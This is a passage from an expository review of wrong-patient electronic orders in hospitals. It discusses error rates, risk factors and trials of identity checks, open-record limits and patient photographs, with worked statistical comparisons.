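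| New York trial, emergency | Order sessions with an event | 158 and 161 |
| New York trial, inpatient | Order sessions with an event | 186 and 185 |
| New York trial, outpatient | Order sessions with an event | 8 and 8 |

Montefiore's rate of 58 excludes false alarms, so it isn't directly comparable to the 2018 rate of 54, which includes them. With false alarms included, Montefiore's rate was 76, and the 2018 rate was nearly 30% lower. This difference doesn't show that errors became rarer, because the hospitals also differed.

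The rate also varies by the kind of order. In the 2018 data, 5,764 of 5,462,029 drug orders were wrong-patient events, or 106 per 100,000, compared with 36 per 100,000 for all other orders. The Swiss rate is probably high partly because it covers only drug orders.

The largest difference is between inpatient and outpatient sessions, with a ratio of about 23 to 1. A likely reason is that a doctor in a clinic usually orders for the one patient in the room, while a hospital doctor orders for many patients who are elsewhere.

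Assuming a rate of 1 in 1,000, Garrod and colleagues estimate that a British teaching hospital with 2.5 million prescribing orders a year would have about 2,500 wrong-patient orders. At Montefiore's rate, the total would be 1,450.

### Orders, sessions and patients

*Wrong-Patient Orders in Obstetrics* (Kern-Goldberger, Kneifati-Hayek and colleagues, 2021) counts order sessions. A session begins when a clinician opens a patient's order file and ends when the clinician places an order for another patient or after 60 minutes, whichever comes first. Each session counts as one opportunity for error because a clinician in the wrong chart may enter several orders.

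If a study counts every cancelled order as an event, its two possible rates have this relationship:

rate per order = rate per session × (average orders in a wrong-patient session ÷ average orders in any session)

Suppose clinicians complete 1,000 sessions of four orders each, and one session is in the wrong chart. If the clinician enters all four orders before noticing, the error rate is 100 per 100,000 whether we count sessions (1 in 1,000) or orders (4 in 4,000). If the clinician notices after one order, the rate per session is still 100, but the rate per order falls to about 25. The near match between the emergency rates of 163 per 100,000 orders and 161 per 100,000 sessions therefore doesn't show that either rate is correct.

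For patients, the risk accumulates over a stay. According to NQF, 1 in 37 hospitalised patients at Montefiore had an order placed for them in error in 2009, and 1 in 6 clinicians placed one. If r is the rate per order and each of a patient's n orders carries an independent risk, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 58 of every 100,000 orders are for the wrong patient, a set of 47 orders has a 1 in 37 chance of including at least one such error. The real number of orders behind that 1 in 37 figure is probably higher, because errors cluster in sessions.

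The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Kern-Goldberger and colleagues compared obstetric patients with women aged 18 to 50 on general medical and surgical wards in the same New York health system. The last three rows below count the same errors, and the per-order and per-patient rates are calculated from the published totals.

| | Obstetric | Medical and surgical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
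| Patients | 45,436 | 12,915 | |
| Sessions per patient | 14.9 | 50.5 | |
| Sessions with an error, per 100,000 sessions | 79.5 | 42.3 | 1.88 |
| Sessions with an error, per 100,000 orders | 16.9 | 13.4 | 1.26 |
| Sessions with an error, per 100 patients | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

Clinicians were almost twice as likely per session to place a wrong-patient order on an obstetric unit as on a medical or surgical ward. But patients on medical or surgical wards were more likely to have such an error during their stay, because clinicians opened their order files more than three times as often. The rate per session is therefore the better measure of how error-prone the work is, while the rate per patient better reflects patients' exposure to errors.

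### Patients who are easily confused

Twins in intensive care share a surname and a birth date, and often a sex. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of Wrong-Patient Orders among Multiple vs Singleton Births*, studied 10,819 infants in six neonatal intensive care units in New York, 14.5% of them twins, triplets or other multiples. All six units already gave newborns distinct temporary names. The rate of wrong-patient orders was 66.0 per 100,000 orders for multiple-birth infants and 41.7 for single-birth infants (adjusted odds ratio 1.75, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.20). Clinicians placed at least one wrong-patient order for 1 in 7 sets of twins and 1 in 3 larger sets.

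The researchers then separated mix-ups between siblings from mix-ups with unrelated infants:

66.0 = 29.9 (siblings) + 36.1 (unrelated infants)

They attribute the whole excess to siblings and put it at 29.9, but the difference from single-birth infants is only 24.3, because multiples had slightly fewer mix-ups with unrelated infants. If a twin shares a unit with 30 unrelated infants, the twin's sibling still accounts for about 25 times as many events as the average unrelated infant, who accounts for 1.2 per 100,000 orders. Some of that difference may come from doctors ordering for both twins in one sitting, which gives them more chances to confuse the two and may also produce more false alarms from duplicate orders.

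Patients on obstetric units are all women of similar age, admitted for the same broad reason. Kern-Goldberger and colleagues suggest that this similarity contributes to the higher rate, as do sudden emergencies that may require urgent orders for several patients at once. The difference was especially large for antibiotics, with 164.6 events per 100,000 orders on obstetric units and 27.3 on the other wards. The retract-and-reorder query may exaggerate such differences, because false alarms are more likely where many patients need the same drug.

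Obstetric units also care for mothers and newborns together, and hospitals typically register a newborn under the mother's name. A shared name can be enough to cause a mix-up even when the two patients have little else in common, as in the earlier case of psychotropic drugs ordered for a baby. The obstetric rates above combine all mix-ups, so they don't show how many were between a mother and her own child.

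### Interruptions and adjacent names

In the early years of computerised ordering, researchers thought that wrong-patient orders came mainly from clicking the name next to the intended one on a list. According to Spector and colleagues, this belief rested on focus groups and surveys. In the Montefiore interviews, researchers instead telephoned clinicians soon after the error. Of the 170 errors these interviews confirmed, only 18 (10.6%) came from adjacent-name clicks, while 137 (80.6%) came from interruptions.

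Opinions about what causes wrong-patient orders can vary with the respondent's job when they aren't collected soon after an error. In a survey by researchers at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, 13 chief medical information officers from around the country mostly blamed poor screen design and the ability to view several charts at once. The hospital's own doctors most often named distraction and fatigue as contributing factors, and described colleagues interrupting them mid-order with questions about other patients. Garrod and colleagues warn that such survey answers may be preconceived opinions. A clinician called about an error made that morning has a specific event to recall instead.

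The interview figures still don't measure how much an interruption raises the risk, because nobody asked the same clinicians about their correct orders. Let e be the share of errors that followed an interruption and k the share of correct orders that did. Then:

odds ratio = [e ÷ (1 − e)] ÷ [k ÷ (1 − k)]

With e at 80.6%, the odds ratio is about 4.2 if interruptions precede half of correct orders, and 16.6 if they precede a fifth. If they precede 80.6% of correct orders, the odds ratio is 1, and interruptions make no difference. The two explanations can also overlap, since a clinician whose attention lapses after an interruption may return to the list and open the wrong chart by clicking the adjacent name.

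An interrupted clinician who returns to the wrong chart could still notice the patient's name at the top of the screen. *Varying rates of patient identity verification when using computerized provider order entry* (Fortman, Hettinger and Howe, 2020) tracked physicians' eye movements in simulated cases and found that they looked at the patient's identifying information for only 62% of orders. This rate differed between the two ordering systems in the study.

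In *Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians*, Lou, Lew and colleagues (2024) used logs from 14 hospitals in Missouri and Illinois to look for an effect of interruptions. They counted each clinician's text messages on 75,546 working days, 295 of which included at least one wrong-patient event. The odds of an event were 1.10 times as high (1.01 to 1.20) on a day with 61 messages as on a day with none. This difference is small given that interruptions supposedly explain four-fifths of errors, but message counts are a crude measure of interruptions. They leave out a nurse asking a question at the desk, and a message that arrives between tasks may not interrupt anything.

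It is also puzzling that the association was strongest among senior physicians (odds ratio 1.20), who sent and received the fewest messages. Trainees sent and received the most but showed no association (0.91). Lou and colleagues suggest that messages may disrupt frequent users less, or that frequent users may use messaging differently.

### Similar names, nearby rooms and workload

A case-control study compares events with similar occasions on which they didn't happen. The Pittsburgh researchers compared 644 likely mix-ups in drug orders with 3,220 control pairs, each made up of orders for two patients, the first of which was not cancelled. Krummrey and colleagues made a similar comparison in their Swiss emergency department.

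Both studies found that the two patients in a mix-up were more likely to be of the same sex and near each other. The Pittsburgh study measured distance between hospital rooms, while the Swiss study measured distance between rooms on the clinicians' computer dashboard. Surnames with similar spelling raised the risk in Pittsburgh, but neither names nor birth dates had a significant association with mix-ups in Switzerland. This difference may come from how clinicians find a patient, since an alphabetical list puts similar surnames together, while a dashboard arranged by room puts neighbouring rooms together.

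Even in Pittsburgh, few of the mix-ups involved patients who were closely alike. The surnames sounded alike in only 1.7% of the mix-ups, compared with 1.2% of control pairs, and almost 40% involved patients of different sexes. Similar names can be dangerous, but they explain few of a hospital's errors, so an alert that appears only for similar names would miss most errors.

The evidence on workload is mixed. *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order* (2020), a study of 13 emergency departments, found that the odds of a wrong-patient event rose by 1.9% with each additional patient per clinician, which would be about 21% for ten more patients. Lou and colleagues found no association with the number of patients but a strong one with the number of ordering sessions. The odds of an event were 2.65 times as high on a day with 39 sessions as on a day with six, but 39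 sessions offer 6.5 times as many chances to make the error. On this evidence, busy days have more errors mainly because clinicians place more orders, with no sign that each session becomes riskier.

Results for night work differ even more. In Pittsburgh, the risk between midnight and 6 a.m. was 1.67 times that of the evening. In the 13 emergency departments, the odds were slightly lower at night than by day (odds ratio 0.958), and the obstetric study by Kern-Goldberger and colleagues found no significant difference. Hospitals have fewer staff at night but also fewer orders, so the balance of staff to orders may differ between units. There is little evidence so far that fatigue contributes. The Pittsburgh researchers estimated fatigue by counting the four-hour blocks of the previous day in which a doctor had placed orders, and the average count was almost identical for mix-ups and controls.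 They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect because they had no data on sleep.

### How many errors reach the patient

*Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* (Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues, 2023) compared errors that clinicians caught with errors that reached patients. The study covered all 293,039 orders for imaging with radiation at a large health system in 2019. The retract-and-reorder query found 148 near misses, and the hospitals had reported to New York State three cases in which the wrong patient received radiation.

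(148 + 3) ÷ 293,039 × 100,000 = 51.5 wrong-patient orders per 100,000

3 ÷ 151 = 2.0% reached the patient, or one for about every 50 near misses

The ratio is very uncertain because it is based on only three cases. An exact 95% interval for the share that reached patients is about 0.4% to 5.7%, or about 240 to 17 near misses per case. The count of near misses also includes false alarms. If 76% were real errors, as in the Montefiore interviews, there were about 113 real near misses, and the ratio falls to 38 to 1.

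The three cases are probably also an undercount, because a hospital can report an unnecessary scan only if somebody realises the wrong person had it. But the near misses exclude orders that radiology staff caught and cancelled themselves, and counting those would lower the share that reached patients.

The ratio measures exposure, not injury. One unnecessary X-ray rarely does noticeable harm, though delaying the X-ray for the patient who needed it might. Hospitals also can't assume the same ratio for drugs. Before a scan, staff usually talk to the patient and may discover that the examination makes no sense. But a bar-code check at the bedside only confirms that a drug is going to the patient named on the order, so it will pass a drug ordered in the wrong chart.

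### Inferring causes from observed rates

The query counts only errors that clinicians quickly correct, so it can miss a real risk factor. Suppose clinicians confuse patients with similar names twice as often as other patients, but correct only 30% of those errors in time, compared with 60% for other patients. The query would flag both groups at the same rate, and a study like the Swiss one would find no association. The low outpatient rate could be misleading for the same reason if errors in clinics are noticed only when test results arrive.

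Differences in working conditions also make these findings hard to interpret. On the obstetric units, senior physicians had 127.0 events per 100,000 sessions, and advanced practice clinicians, such as nurse practitioners, had 47.3. This gap is weak evidence of a difference in care or skill, because the physicians were more likely to be handling emergencies in the delivery rooms. Lou and colleagues likewise acknowledge that heavy messaging may just reflect a hectic day. They adjusted for the number of patients and the clinical service, but not for how complex the patients' conditions were.

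The comparison of multiple-birth with single-birth infants is stronger because both groups were in the same units. Multiple-birth infants were confused with unrelated infants slightly less often than single-birth infants were (36.1 against 41.7 events per 100,000 orders). This rate should have been higher if multiple-birth infants had more errors because they were sicker or their care was more rushed. The excess appeared only between siblings, so their resemblance, or the practice of treating them together, is a much more plausible cause than general workload.

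There is no equivalent check for interruptions. Lou and colleagues suggest delivering messages at natural breaks, such as after a clinician signs an order or closes a chart. A hospital could test whether interruptions cause wrong-patient orders by randomly choosing which clinicians get their messages at these breaks.

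## Randomised trials of ways to prevent wrong-patient orders

Most studies of why wrong-patient orders happen compare clinicians who were already working in different conditions. Randomised trials select at random which clinicians get a safeguard, so with thousands of clinicians the groups should have similar workloads, experience and patients.

Jason Adelman has led three large trials, which tested identity checks, a limit on open records, and patient photographs. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, because each safeguard is a setting in the clinician's software. They compared the groups using retract-and-reorder events.

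### Clicking or typing the patient's identity

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues compared two identity checks with no check among 4,028 clinicians. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a summary of the team's research, describes both checks. The ID-verify alert showed the patient's name, gender and age when the clinician opened the order screen, and the clinician could dismiss it with one click. ID-reentry kept the order screen locked until the clinician typed the patient's initials, gender and age. For a 76-year-old man called Donald Duck, the clinician would type "dd76m", according to an example on Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registry entries.

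Both checks appeared once per order session, and again if the clinician left the order screen and came back. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports that the trial covered 3,281,544 orders in four hospitals. Clinicians placed these orders in 901,776 sessions, so one check covered between three and four orders on average.

The alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). ID-reentry reduced the odds by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). Because these events are so rare, their rates fell by almost exactly the same percentages.

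Both odds ratios compare a check with no check. Dividing one by the other compares typing with clicking:

0.60 ÷ 0.84 = 0.71

An approximate 95% interval for this ratio is 0.57 to 0.90. The interval is probably too wide, because the calculation treats the two results as independent although they share a control group. Typing very likely prevented more events than clicking did.

The effect on real errors may have been larger than the odds ratios suggest. In the team's telephone interviews, 23.8% of flagged events turned out to be false alarms, and an identity check gives a clinician little reason to stop cancelling duplicate orders. If the number of false alarms stayed the same, the whole reduction came from real errors:

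ID-reentry: (0.60 − 0.238) ÷ 0.762 = 0.48

ID-verify alert: (0.84 − 0.238) ÷ 0.762 = 0.79

On that assumption, ID-reentry prevented about half of the errors that the query can detect, and the alert about a fifth.

The trial measured how often errors happened but not what clinicians looked at, so any explanation of why typing worked better is an inference. A clinician can click an alert away without reading it, and probably does so more often as the click becomes a habit. To type "dd76m", the clinician has to recall or look up the patient's initials, age and gender. Details typed from memory describe the patient the clinician has in mind, so they are evidence of intent that doesn't depend on the open chart. If that chart belongs to a different patient, the details won't match and the screen will stay locked.

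A clinician who copies the details from the top of the screen will unlock the wrong chart, but has to look at them first. Doctors in a Bronx emergency department that later adopted a similar check said it made them notice a wrong selection before they typed anything. The check may therefore work mostly by making clinicians look at the details, and only seldom by rejecting an entry.

The check can also fail when doctors copy the patient's details. In the Bronx department, these stayed visible behind the window, so a hurried doctor could type them in without thinking about who the patient was. Even typing from memory won't catch the error if two patients share initials, age and gender, as twins may, and as the two 55-year-old men with the same name did.

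Another possible explanation is the delay. Typing takes longer than clicking, and a pause of a few seconds may be enough for someone to realise they are in the wrong chart. The two groups differed in how much they had to read, type and wait, so separating their effects would take another group of clinicians who had to wait just as long but only had to click.

### What ID-reentry costs

According to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, a report on the Bronx check, ID-reentry added 6.6 seconds to each session in Adelman's trial. A clinician with 39 order sessions in a day would spend a little over four minutes on it.

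To compare this cost with the benefit, we need a rate of errors without the check. In the later trial of open records, clinicians who could open up to four records had 88 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000. Using that as the baseline:

88 × (1 − 0.60) ≈ 35 events prevented per 100,000 sessions

100,000 × 6.6 seconds ≈ 183 hours

183 ÷ 35 ≈ 5 hours of clinicians' time per event prevented

This estimate is only a rough guide to scale because its inputs come from different studies. The odds ratio is from the 2013 paper, the 6.6 seconds is a second-hand figure for the same trial, and the baseline is from a trial that began more than four years later. The estimate also depends on how well clinicians know the system. In the Bronx department, the check initially added 6.2 seconds, but it added 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system better. At 4.0 seconds, the time spent falls to about 3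 hours per event.

The setting matters far more. The table below repeats the calculation using each setting's baseline rate from the open-records trial, assuming that ID-reentry takes 6.6 seconds and has the same odds ratio in every setting.

| Setting | Events per 100,000 sessions | Events prevented | Hours per event prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 88.0 | 35 | 5 |
| Inpatient | 185.1 | 74 | 2.5 |
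| Emergency | 161.3 | 65 | 2.8 |
| Outpatient | 8.2 | 3.3 | 56 |

A hospital that wanted to use ID-reentry sparingly would do well to leave it out of its clinics. The quicker alert could also make sense in some places. It prevents 40% as many events as ID-reentry, so it takes less time per event prevented if a clinician can read and dismiss it in less than about 2.6 seconds (40% of the 6.6 seconds that ID-reentry takes).

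ID-reentry takes five hours of clinicians' time to prevent one error that the clinician would have corrected within 10 minutes anyway, so the case for it depends on the errors that nobody would have caught. In the study of imaging orders, there were about 50 near misses for each patient who received a scan meant for someone else. If ID-reentry reduces both by the same proportion, preventing one such scan would take about 260 hours of clinicians' time. The imaging ratio is so uncertain that the figure could be anywhere from about 90 to 1,250 hours. No comparable ratio is available for drug orders, where the harm can be much greater.

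### One open record or four

Another way to keep clinicians from ordering in the wrong chart is to let them open only one at a time, as US safety guidance recommended in 2016. Weatherford and colleagues say the recommendation drew on expert opinion and qualitative research, and they cite the interviews from Adelman's first study. In those interviews, clinicians said they had sometimes stayed in the wrong record after switching records to deal with an interruption. Adelman told Columbia University Irving Medical Center in an interview that the recommendation rested on the opinion of safety experts, not on trials or observational studies.

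His team tested the rule at a large New York health system from October 2015 to April 2017. They randomly limited 1,669 clinicians to one open record at a time and let another 1,687 have up to four open at once. The 3,356 clinicians placed 12,140,298 orders for 543,490 patients in 4,486,631 sessions. They knew that a study was under way. According to the registry entry reproduced by Montefiore Einstein, the investigators would explain its purpose by email and through the hospital's computer system. Knowing about the study may have made both groups more careful than usual.

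Limiting clinicians to one open record made no detectable difference. Clinicians with one record had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, and those with up to four had 88.0 (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20). The lower end of the interval corresponds to a 10% reduction, or about 9 events per 100,000 sessions, so even at that end the limit looks much weaker than ID-reentry.

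| Setting | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Sessions with one record open in the unrestricted group |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20) | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.11) | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 0.94 (0.70 to 1.28) | 83.4% |
| All settings | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.20) | 66.2% |

The overall odds ratio is higher than the ratio in any single setting. The restricted group must have placed slightly more of its orders in settings where errors are common, so the extra 3% is not evidence that the limit caused errors.

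The trial's main weakness, shown in the last column, is that clinicians who were free to open four records still completed 66.2% of their sessions with only one open. Both groups worked the same way in those sessions, so the trial could detect an effect only through the remaining third.

How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that having several records open multiplies the risk of an error by m, and that the sessions are otherwise alike. The expected ratio between the restricted and unrestricted groups is then:

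ratio = 1 ÷ (share with one record open + share with several open × m)

For inpatients, a doubling of the risk would give a ratio of 1 ÷ (0.537 + 0.463 × 2), or 0.68. The lower end of the trial's interval for inpatients is 0.89, so a doubling is very unlikely. A ratio of 0.89 corresponds to an increase in risk of about 27%, so the trial could have missed an increase of up to that size. In emergency departments, several records were open more often, but the interval is wider, and the equivalent limit is about 31%.

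Within the unrestricted group, errors did become more common as clinicians opened more records. Adelman says this association largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the setting, because clinicians in hospitals and emergency departments opened more records and made more errors. He suspects that having many records open is a sign of a busy environment with many interruptions. This comparison wasn't randomised, since clinicians chose how many records to open, but it agrees with the trial.

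### How US guidance dropped the one-record rule

The rule was in the SAFER Guides, a set of federal recommendations on the safe use of electronic health records. The US health department's office for health information technology, then known as ONC, first published the guides in 2014. Since 2022, a Medicare and Medicaid payment programme has required hospitals to assess their compliance with the guides every year.

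*Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable, Scalable, and Improve Patient Safety*, an account by AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the research, notes that the trial did not support the one-record recommendation, which the Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor, also made. After reviewing the literature for a new edition in 2024, Weatherford and colleagues removed the one-record limit and did not replace it with another.

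They cite the trial and several non-randomised studies. *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order*, a study of 13 emergency departments, found no effect, as its title indicates. Udeh, Canfield and Briskin (2021), in *Association between limiting the number of open records in a tele-critical care*, found no significant reduction in wrong-patient orders among clinicians who treat intensive-care patients remotely.

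Clinicians told researchers that they found the restricted systems inefficient. They also said they got around the limit by using a colleague's log-in or giving orders verbally, both of which carry their own risks.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest increase in wrong-patient orders from having several records open, as the calculation above shows, so AHRQ overstates the result when it says that this "does not increase wrong-patient orders". The decision to drop the rule doesn't depend on that claim, because the trial tested the only thing a hospital can control, which is how many records its clinicians may open. If clinicians mostly keep to one record when they have a choice, a ban on opening more can prevent fewer errors.

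### Patient photographs

A photograph in the patient's record could show a clinician at a glance that the wrong chart is open. Adelman argues that people process images faster and with less effort than words. Non-randomised studies had linked photographs with fewer wrong-patient orders, and his team set out to test the photographs in a trial (NCT03626766).

Montefiore Einstein's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors* describes separate designs for two brands of record system. In Allscripts, all clinicians would see a verification alert when placing orders, and chance would decide whether it included a photograph. In Epic, the researchers would place photographs in the alert, in the banner that identifies the patient on screen, in both or in neither. This is a two-by-two factorial design:

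| | No photograph in alert | Photograph in alert |
|---|---|---|
| No photograph in banner | No photograph | Alert only |
| Photograph in banner | Banner only | Banner and alert |

Syfrah (2018) lists 10,426 participants at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore and at Columbia and Weill Cornell in New York. The trial began in November 2021, and data collection for its main outcome ended in October 2023. No one was blinded, and blinding the clinicians would have been impossible.

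All three groups with photographs placed significantly fewer wrong-patient orders than the group without them, according to AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*. The banner and the alert did not differ significantly. Adelman said that adding the alert to the banner brought a small further improvement, but it was not statistically significant and probably not worth the alert fatigue, in which people who see too many alerts tend to stop paying attention to them. He therefore favours the banner, which clinicians don't have to click.

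The investigators posted results to the trial registry in March 2025, but AHRQ's account gives no rates, odds ratios or confidence intervals. Without them, we cannot tell whether photographs work better or worse than ID-reentry. "No significant difference" between the banner and the alert could mean that they were almost equally effective, or that the trial had too few events to detect a difference.

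The effect also depends on how many patients have a photograph. About 40% did when the study started, and the team spent three months trying to raise that share by training staff and letting patients photograph themselves at registration kiosks. If photographs halved the errors for patients who had one and made no difference for the rest, 40% coverage would reduce errors by 20% overall. A hospital with few photographs on file would likely see a smaller reduction than the trial found, even if it copied the display.

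The result for the alert is harder to interpret than the one for the banner. The 2013 alert reduced events by 16% without a photograph. If clinicians in the no-photograph group saw no alert, the group with photographs only in the alert benefited from both the alert and the photograph, and the comparison can't show how much the photograph contributed. The Allscripts design would have isolated the photograph's effect, because both groups would have had an alert, but AHRQ reports results only for the Epic design.

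The results of the two identity-check trials are compatible because the trials compared different kinds of check. In the 2013 trial, the more demanding check, ID-reentry, worked better. In the photograph trial, a banner photograph that required no action did about as well as a pop-up photograph that interrupted clinicians and required a click, but no group had to type anything. The photograph trial therefore gives a hospital a reason to prefer a banner photograph to a pop-up one, but not to switch off ID-reentry if it already uses it.

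### When a safeguard changes what clinicians notice

All three trials counted only errors that clinicians quickly corrected themselves. A safeguard can therefore change the count either by preventing errors or by changing how often clinicians notice them, and the ratio that a trial observes is the product of the two effects:

observed ratio = (errors made with safeguard ÷ errors made without) × (share corrected with safeguard ÷ share corrected without)

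The invented example below shows how much this could matter. Without a check, clinicians make 100 errors and quickly correct 60. In every other row, the query finds 36 corrected errors, so the trial would report the same ratio of 0.60 (36/60).

| What the check does | Errors made | Quickly corrected | Not quickly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Prevents errors of every kind equally | 60 | 36 | 24 |
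| Prevents only errors that clinicians would have corrected | 76 | 36 | 40 |
| Prevents nothing, but makes clinicians less watchful | 100 | 36 | 64 |

The figure in the last column, which matters most to patients, falls by 40% in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises by 60% in the third.

The third case is implausible for ID-reentry. A clinician who has just typed the patient's details might trust the chart more and check it less afterwards, but the share of errors corrected would have to fall from 60% to 36% to explain the whole result. The third case is more plausible for the ID-verify alert, because a fall from 60% to about 50% would produce its odds ratio of 0.84.

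The second case is a more serious possibility for both checks. Some clinicians realise they are in the wrong chart a minute after signing an order. If an identity check only helps these clinicians notice sooner, it saves them from cancelling the order but doesn't help patients whose doctors would never have noticed. This would be most likely if the alertness that lets a clinician respond to the check would also let them catch the error later. But a clinician who never looks at the patient's name after signing may still look when the check requires it. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities.

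A photograph in the banner could bias the count in the opposite direction. If it stays on screen after the clinician signs an order, it may prompt corrections that would not otherwise have happened, which would raise the count. The count fell anyway, so if photographs do prompt more corrections, they prevented more errors than the trial suggests.

The same problem affects the negative result for open records. Suppose the limit reduced errors by 20%, and having a single chart on screen raised the share that clinicians corrected from 60% to 75%. The two changes would cancel out (0.80 × 1.25 = 1), and the trial would find no difference even though the number of uncorrected errors had halved. There is no evidence that this happened. The known workarounds would probably have made the limit look better than it was, because if a clinician makes an error under a colleague's log-in and reorders under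 their own, the query doesn't link the two orders.

Counting only errors that reach patients would avoid the bias, but such errors are too rare for a trial of ordinary size. In the imaging study, the hospitals reported about one per 100,000 orders. At that rate, each group in the 2013 trial, with about 1.1 million orders, would have had about 11 such errors. A safeguard as effective as ID-reentry would have cut that to about 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

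Even so, researchers continue to use self-corrected errors alone as the main outcome. PlainTrial, a website that summarises registered trials, describes a trial in newborn intensive care that uses this outcome to test pictographs shown in both the banner and a verification alert.

In addition to retract-and-reorder events, a future trial could count the wrong-patient orders that pharmacists, nurses and radiology staff catch. The ordering clinician failed to notice these errors, which are probably much more common than errors that reach patients. Both counts should fall if a check prevents errors of every kind, but only the retract-and-reorder count should fall if the check just makes clinicians notice their own mistakes sooner.

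## Before-and-after and cohort studies of prevention

Hospitals often switch on a safeguard for every clinician on the same day, which leaves no randomised group for comparison. Researchers can still compare error rates before and after that day, or run a cohort study, which compares patients who happened to get the safeguard with patients who didn't. A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changed at about the same time, and a cohort study can mislead if the two groups already differed. Like the trials, most of the ordering studies below count retract-and-reorder events, so they miss errors that nobody quickly corrects.

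### Forced pauses

The randomised trial of identity checks did not show whether ID-reentry beat the one-click alert because clinicians had to type or because they had to wait. In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a wait without typing in five New York emergency departments. A window opened at the start of each order session and asked clinicians to confirm the patient's identity, and they could not close it for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient events fell immediately by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Clinician, and after two years the rate was still 24.8% below its original level.

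The 30% reduction lies between the 16% for the one-click alert and the 40% for ID-reentry, as we would expect if the delay causes part of the reduction. The comparison is rough because the trial covered whole hospitals and this study covered only emergency departments.

To allow for other changes over the same months, Green and colleagues used inpatients as a parallel control. The calculation divides one change by the other:

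adjusted ratio = (emergency rate after ÷ before) ÷ (inpatient rate after ÷ before)

If the inpatient rate had also fallen by 10%, the adjusted ratio would be 0.70 ÷ 0.90 = 0.78, and only a 22% reduction would be attributed to the window. The reduction persisted with this control, so a hospital-wide cause, such as a software update, is unlikely, but a change confined to the emergency departments is still possible. The two-year result is weaker evidence, because staff and working practices can change a lot in that time. For the same reason, the shrinking of the reduction from 30% to 24.8% is poor evidence that clinicians had stopped paying attention to the window.

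Clinicians kept the window open for 4.2 seconds on average, which added about two minutes to a shift and took 1.5 hours of physicians' time per event prevented. The estimate for ID-reentry in emergency departments was 2.8 hours, but these five departments seem to have had more errors to prevent. At the rate assumed for ID-reentry, 161 events per 100,000 sessions, the pause would take about 2.4 hours per event, so the two methods require similar amounts of physicians' time.

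At 4.2 seconds each, about 1,290 windows fit into 1.5 hours. Clinicians in the same study backed out of roughly 1 in 200 sessions because they had selected the wrong patient, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*. So they backed out about six times for every event that disappeared from the count. They would presumably have noticed many of these mistakes before signing anyway. But the count would not include errors that they would never have corrected, so the window may have prevented more harm than the 30% suggests.

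The smaller pilot in the Bronx required clinicians to type the patient's initials and year of birth instead of waiting through a timed pause. They had a second try in case they mistyped, and could not continue if they failed again. Over eight weeks, wrong-patient events in the emergency department averaged 4 a week, down 35% from 6.125. If the earlier average also covers eight weeks, events fell from 49 to 32. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio of 32 to 49 is then 0.42 to 1.02, which just includes no effect. The pilot also did not adjust its weekly counts for the number of orders.

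The department's share of all wrong-patient events in the health system fell from 37% to 19%. Together with the weekly counts, those shares imply that events outside the department rose from about 10 a week to about 17, which accounts for part of the fall. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* doesn't explain this rise. If its cause also affected the emergency department, the check prevented far more than 35% of events there. But the counts may simply vary that much from one period to another, in which case the 35% drop is weak evidence that the check worked.

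### Distinct names for newborns

Another approach is to make patients easier to tell apart. Newborns need a wristband even if their parents haven't chosen a name yet, so some hospitals register them all as Babyboy or Babygirl. In *Use of temporary names for newborns and associated risks*, Adelman, Aschner and colleagues (2015) replaced these names in a 50-bed neonatal intensive care unit with ones built on the mother's first name. In Columbia University's example, Babygirl Jackson became Wendysgirl Jackson, and twins were numbered 1Wendysgirl and 2Wendysgirl.

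In a two-year before-and-after study, retract-and-reorder events fell by 36.3%. After accounting for orders placed in the same session, the odds ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.97), so the true reduction in the odds could be from 3% to 58%. The new names were conspicuous, so they may have made staff more careful about identity in general. Childs and Carr (2015), in *Distinct NICU newborn naming linked to reduced error*, report that the largest reductions were in orders from doctors in training and in orders for boys. Distinct names should help girls just as much, so the difference between the sexes is probably due to chance.

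Since January 2019 the Joint Commission has required US hospitals to give newborns distinct names. This helps less with siblings than with unrelated babies, because siblings' names still differ by only one character. Clinicians in the six New York units described earlier still confused twins with each other, although all six units already used distinct names. The new names may also make it easier to confuse a baby with her mother, since Wendysgirl Jackson will appear near Wendy Jackson on an alphabetical list. A study in a unit that treats only babies would not detect those mix-ups.

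### Photographs, and who gets one

Two large cohort studies compared orders for patients with and without a photograph in their record. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied an adult emergency department in Boston. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, studied inpatients at three children's hospitals in Atlanta. The Atlanta rates below come from dividing the published counts.

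| | Boston, adults | Atlanta, children |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 71,851 | 85,767 |
| Unit counted | 2,558,746 orders | 3,414,770 order sessions |
| Share with a photograph | 23% | 17% |
| Events per 100,000 without a photograph | 186 | 30 |
| Events per 100,000 with a photograph | 133 | 16 |
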